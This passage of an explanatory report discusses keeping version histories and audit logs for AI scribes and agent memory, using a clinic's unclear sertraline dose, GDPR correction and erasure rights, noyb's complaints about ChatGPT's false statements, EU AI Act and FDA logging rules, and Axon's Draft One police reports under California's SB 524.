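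The clinic's assistant should therefore be able to add entries and change their status, but not edit or erase old versions. The storage system, rather than the assistant, can record the history. Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, for example, describes a field, filled in at the time of an operation, that identifies who performed it.

### What the doctor needs to review a change

Suppose the assistant wants to replace the unclear 50 mg with an imputed 25 mg. If the clinic reviews changes before they take effect, as Anthropic's dreaming allows, the doctor could see this:

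| | |
|---|---|
| **Before** | sertraline 50 mg [dose unclear at 03:12] |
| **After** | sertraline 25 mg [inferred from March prescription; dose unclear at 03:12] |
| **Reason** | The recording is unclear and the last prescription says 25 mg |
| **Source** | Recording at 03:12; March prescription |
| **Also uses this dose** | Draft repeat prescription; summary for the pharmacy |
| **Way back** | Restore the previous entry and its mark |

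The source cited in a correction should open the recording itself, because the stated reason is only the assistant's account, and a second model may not be a good judge of it. In Dai and colleagues' study, the models that read logs overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words.

The list of other documents matters because restoring the dose in the note doesn't correct a prescription already based on the wrong one. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes a system that links each conclusion to the facts it depends on, so that when a fact changes, the system can list what to re-examine. Park hasn't yet tested the system on work that passes between several agents.

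Earlier versions also have to be kept long enough for someone to notice the error. Anthropic keeps them for 30 days, which may be too short, because a doctor may not discover a wrong dose until the patient returns three months later. A clinic would have to export those versions or keep its own history.

### What a history costs

Text takes little space. In Qin and Lu's tests, the facts from about 48 conversations took up roughly half a megabyte, and the index for searching them took up about 2.5 megabytes. Extracting the facts cost more than storing them, and the savings covered that cost only after about 70 questions. The clinic's recordings take more space, about 7 megabytes for a 15-minute visit at modest quality. Keeping originals also cancels the space saved by merging notes. MEMOIR's merges shrank the notes in active use by 1.4%, but the originals stayed in the archive.

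Old entries can also return through search, because an outdated sentence may match a question better than the newer one. Qin and Lu found that removing superseded passages from the search results cut outdated answers to questions about changed facts from 23.6% to 10.9%. The filter also removed some passages that the model needed, and accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. Across all 500 questions in the benchmark, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. One reason is that answering a question such as "how many films have I watched?" requires every entry, but the filter treated the earlier ones as outdated. A clinic would want such a filter when looking up a patient's current dose, but would need the old entries to count how often the dose has changed.

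The most serious drawback is the risk to privacy, because a superseded or revoked entry is still on file. If a patient wants a remark erased, or the law requires it, the clinic has to destroy the old versions, the search index and anything derived from them. LEDGER also removes the raw messages behind a deleted value and every message that mentions it, and blocks them from being stored again. When users described what to forget without pointing to a message, the deleted value never reached the model under LEDGER. Sending the full history exposed it in 46 questions, but the test setup gave that method no way to carry out such requests.

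LEDGER's deletion doesn't reach backups, cached answers or logs of earlier runs, so somebody has to clear those separately. A log outside the agent's control is especially hard to clear because it is meant to prevent changes. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a log that encrypts the content of events and can disclose them one at a time. If each event has its own key, the clinic could make one event unreadable by destroying its key, leaving the rest of the chain intact.

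## When does the law require erasing, marking or correcting?

A full history of changes helps a doctor check her assistant's work, but some laws require a clinic to erase parts of that history, and others forbid erasing them. The European Union's main law on erasure is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, including most of what an AI scribe or an agent's memory stores about patients and clients.

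### Correcting, erasing and restricting

The GDPR has its own versions of filling in, deleting and flagging. The table summarises them from the copy of *Chapter III* on the website of Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD.

| Right | When a patient can use it | What the clinic has to do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction and completion (Article 16) | The data are wrong or incomplete | Correct them or add what is missing, for example in a statement from the patient | None in the article itself |
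| Erasure (Article 17) | For example, the clinic no longer needs the data, or she has withdrawn the consent it relied on | Destroy them | The clinic needs them for a legal duty, public health, research, legal claims or free expression |
| Restriction (Article 18) | For example, she disputes their accuracy | Keep them but stop using them | She agrees to a use, or it serves a legal claim, another person's rights or an important public interest |

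Restriction is the closest of these to a flag. The GDPR defines it as "the marking of stored personal data" to limit their future use, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Restriction of processing*. Unlike a bracketed note such as "[dose unclear]", this mark limits what the clinic may do with the entry. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *The right of restriction (Article 18 of the GDPR)* that the clinic may store restricted data but needs the person's permission for most other actions, including deletion.

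Suppose the patient says she has never taken 50 mg of sertraline and asks the clinic to restrict that entry. Until the clinic has checked the dose, the assistant may not delete the entry, merge it into a summary or use it for a repeat prescription unless she agrees. A nightly job that rewrites notes must therefore recognise restricted entries and leave them unchanged.

A person can also ask for restriction to stop an organisation from destroying data. *Article 18 Right to restriction of processing* covers data that the organisation no longer needs but the person needs for a legal claim. If a wrong dose harmed the patient, she may want the clinic to keep the faulty note as evidence, while the clinic might prefer to delete it.

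These rights belong to the person the data describe, so neither the doctor nor the assistant can invoke them. But the clinic can't wait for a request, because Article 5 requires it to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. When the assistant finds that the noise of a scraping chair obscures the dose, the clinic has a reason to check the dose even if the patient never sees the note.

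Article 16 entitles the patient to have wrong data corrected, and a good guess doesn't count as a correction. If she takes 50 mg, an inferred dose of 25 mg is still wrong, whether or not it is flagged.

A patient who finds a wrong dose in her record will usually get it corrected rather than erased, because many countries require clinics to keep medical records for years, and Article 17 has an exception for legal duties, among others. She has a stronger case for erasing a remark about her neighbour that the scribe picked up by accident, because the clinic hardly needs it for treatment. The neighbour also has a right to ask for its erasure.

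Under the US privacy rules for medical records (HIPAA), providers handle a disputed entry by adding to the record instead of erasing from it. A patient can ask for an amendment, and if the provider agrees, it attaches or links the amendment to the entry. If the provider refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which the provider must include when it later shares the entry.

### False statements by chatbots

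A chatbot's false statement may not exist anywhere until a user asks a question, unlike a scribe's note, which is stored text that somebody can find and change. The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI that test whether the same rights apply to both.

The first case concerns a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date because it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would also block all other information about him, including what was true.

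The second concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), the answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crime was invented, but the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town were right. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output, adjust the model and pay a fine.

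OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint was about an older version of ChatGPT, which it had since improved by adding online search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but argues that the false information may still be inside the model. It also argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shows users.

noyb also rejects OpenAI's notice that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" as a substitute for accuracy. Such a notice is in effect one flag on every answer. It gives a reader no more reason to doubt the murders than the name of the town, much as the general warning in Zhan and colleagues' experiments made agents distrust good and bad memories alike.

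It isn't settled whether an invented statement is personal data. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, points out that a hallucination is new text, not a copy of a wrong entry in the training data. On this view, whether the GDPR covers it depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. A story that combines a man's real name, family and town with a prison sentence would look factual to most readers. If the GDPR didn't cover such a statement, he would have no GDPR right to have it corrected or erased.

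Even a person who has these rights may struggle to find out what a company holds. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a separate complaint from the Netherlands, by someone who had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data in its training material. OpenAI replied that the material is not indexed by person. It could search for a specific identifier, and it found no instance of the person's email address. Such a search can't find every passage about someone.

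OpenAI offered to filter the person's verified data out of future training and not to train on content from their account. The regulator closed the case after the person didn't answer its last letter, so it didn't rule on whether the offer was enough. Filtering wouldn't necessarily stop a model from making up claims about someone, because models can do that without a false source in their training data.

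Both of noyb's complaints have reached the Irish regulator. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the birthday case reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in December 2025. The regulator had become the lead authority in the Holmen case by June 2025, and noyb listed that case as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing.

The clinic's position is easier as long as its entries stay in a file. If it trains its next scribe on old notes, it faces a smaller version of OpenAI's problem, because erasing a note doesn't remove what the scribe learned from it. The clinic would have to honour erasure requests before each round of training and record which notes went into which model.

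### Duties to keep a history

The EU's AI Act requires record-keeping only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.

The developer of a system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). An organisation that uses the system must do the same, and must also assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority (European Commission, *Article 26*).

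Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to spot malfunctions, interpret the system's output, override or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

None of these articles expressly requires a log to keep the old content of a changed entry. A log line such as "note 4127 changed, 12 June, 21:40" might be enough to monitor the system, but the doctor couldn't learn from it that the dose used to be 50 mg.

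EU lawmakers have postponed these duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, sets these dates:

| High-risk system | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, including some in law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

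The duties generally don't apply to a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An ambient scribe that only transcribes and summarises may not be high-risk, so a clinic can't rely on the AI Act to give it a usable history.

A US rule applies to electronic records that companies keep for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), such as data from a drug trial. Section 11.10(e), published on the government's eCFR website, requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes "shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record.

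Suppose our clinic takes part in an antidepressant trial, and the assistant replaces an unclear "50 mg" in the trial data with "25 mg [inferred from March prescription]". Marking the new figure as inferred would not satisfy the FDA's rule, because the old figure must also remain readable. A tombstone that omitted the old dose would presumably fail for the same reason. The rule also requires the audit trail to record changes independently, and an assistant that writes its own log would have trouble meeting that requirement.

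### A police report with blanks

Draft One, a product of the US company Axon, turns audio from police body cameras into draft reports. EFF, a digital rights group, investigated it in 2025 using police records, emails and Axon's manuals. The software uses a variant of ChatGPT and works only from what people said, so it has no information about anything the camera filmed but nobody mentioned.

Draft One marks some gaps with placeholders in square brackets where an officer might add an observation. The officer can fill them in or quickly delete them. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* also warns that transcripts can contain misheard words. According to the guide, the software prompts the officer for missing details before drafting, and officers should ignore any of these AI-generated suggestions that aren't relevant.

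After editing, the officer signs a statement that they have reviewed the report, then copies the text into the police department's system. At the time of EFF's investigation, the draft disappeared when the officer closed the window. The department had no record of which words came from the software, how much the officer had changed, or which placeholders the officer had deleted without filling in.

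For example, a man on a recording might say "yeah" several times while an officer talks to him about a fight. He may be agreeing or only showing that he is listening, one of the ambiguities that EFF raises.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| First draft by the software | "Mr Hill agreed that he had pushed his neighbour. [Describe any injuries.]" |
| Report signed by the officer | "Mr Hill agreed that he had pushed his neighbour." |

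With both versions, Mr Hill's lawyer can see that the software wrote the apparent confession, that the officer left it in, and that nobody answered the question about injuries. She can then ask for the recording and listen to the "yeah". With only the signed report, she can't tell whether the officer heard an admission or overlooked the software's guess, and the officer may not remember.

Axon made this choice deliberately. One of its product managers said at a public discussion that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors. He said customers needn't worry about extra copies because the draft isn't stored in the cloud. Another Axon employee compared the software to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every draft.

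That comparison has some merit, because an officer's own half-finished sentences may show little except how they write. But EFF answers that a word processor doesn't compose the text. A Draft One report combines text from the software and the officer, and without the first draft nobody can tell which parts came from which.

EFF reports that Axon has promoted its audit log as its main transparency measure. When EFF examined such logs, they showed whether an officer had requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but not what the draft contained. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they couldn't list which reports had used the software. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the end of each such report, so it could search for "draft one" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. The disclosure didn't show which sentences to check.

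### What California requires

California's law SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025, adds the missing history. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group that tracks AI laws, a police department whose officers write reports with AI has to:

- state in the report that AI helped to write it, and name the program
- have the officer sign to confirm that the report is accurate
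- keep the first AI draft as long as the official report
- keep an audit trail showing who used the AI and which recordings it worked from

Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing* reports that the disclosure must appear on every page. The law also limits what vendors may do with police data. Only the signed report counts as the officer's statement, so a lawyer can't present a mistake in the AI draft as something the officer said.

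A California Assembly analysis lists the Police Chief's Association and the Peace Officers Research Association of California among the bill's opponents. The bill's supporters included the privacy group Oakland Privacy and Los Angeles County's board of supervisors. In a California State Senate press release, the head of the state's public defenders' association argued that police narratives too often become "the default truth", even when they contain errors.

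The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Vince (2025) noted in *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines* that departments already using such tools had to update their procedures. When the law was still a bill, EFF wrote that Draft One, as designed, couldn't comply with it. A Californian department can therefore use such software only if the vendor changes it or somebody saves the draft before the window closes.

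An analysis for the California Legislature defines the first draft of a police report as the initial text produced solely by AI. If an officer dislikes that draft and generates another, the department may have to keep only the first, even if the signed report is based on the second. EFF notes in its guide to requesting these records that California exempts police narratives from disclosure, so the public may not see either draft. The drafts will mainly help judges, lawyers and auditors.

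Utah's lighter law from the same year, SB 180, requires a disclaimer and a certificate that the officer has checked the report, according to EFF's review of 2025. Mr Hill's lawyer would learn from a disclaimer that software may have written the apparent confession, but without a duty to keep the draft, she may be unable to find out whether it did.

### Keeping a log of what you erased

A clinic that has to erase a remark might also have to keep a log of what its AI system did with it. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't cover data that an organisation needs to meet a legal duty. But an organisation can't keep a whole note merely because it has to keep a log, so it has to work out which details the log needs to include.

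The simplest way is to store events separately from content. Suppose a patient mentions that her neighbour drinks too much, the assistant files the remark, and the neighbour later asks for its erasure. If the clinic has no legal reason to keep the remark, it could proceed like this:

| Where the remark is | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The note, its old versions, the search index and any summaries | Destroys the remark in each |
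| The recording of the visit | Cuts out that passage and keeps the rest, so that staff can still check the doses |
| A letter to another clinic | Tells the recipient about the erasure |
| Backups | Lets them expire, and repeats the erasure if anyone restores one first |
| The event log | Keeps "entry 4127 erased on request, 25 June" |

Article 19 of the GDPR requires the step involving the other clinic. An organisation that corrects, erases or restricts personal data must tell everyone it passed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can hardly do this without a record of where the data went, so some logging is necessary for erasure to work. The list of erased entries is also useful for the backups, because without it a restored copy could bring the remark back unnoticed.

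The tombstone in the event log must not reveal what was erased. "Removed: remark about neighbour's drinking" would defeat the erasure. A code computed from the deleted text, such as a hash in a hash chain, can also reveal the text if it is short. There are perhaps a few dozen plausible doses of sertraline, so anyone with the code could compute the code for each dose and see which one matches. A random entry number is safer, although it is still personal data if somebody can link it to the patient.

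Limiting access reduces that risk. The clinic could let its doctors see that an entry is missing, but let only the system's auditor see the log of who removed it and why. The FDA's rules similarly require companies to let only authorised people access their electronic records.

Some logs have to contain personal data. For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the log to include the input data that led to each match and the names of the people who verified the result. The log would be of little use without these details, so the organisation has to protect them by limiting access and setting a fixed date for deletion.

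Retention periods can differ by type of data. The clinic might keep event logs for two years and old versions of notes for one, but it would have to keep an individual version longer if a law, a trial or a dispute required it. An assistant that deletes old versions in a nightly clean-up needs a way to recognise these exceptions, or it could destroy the version that the patient needs in court.
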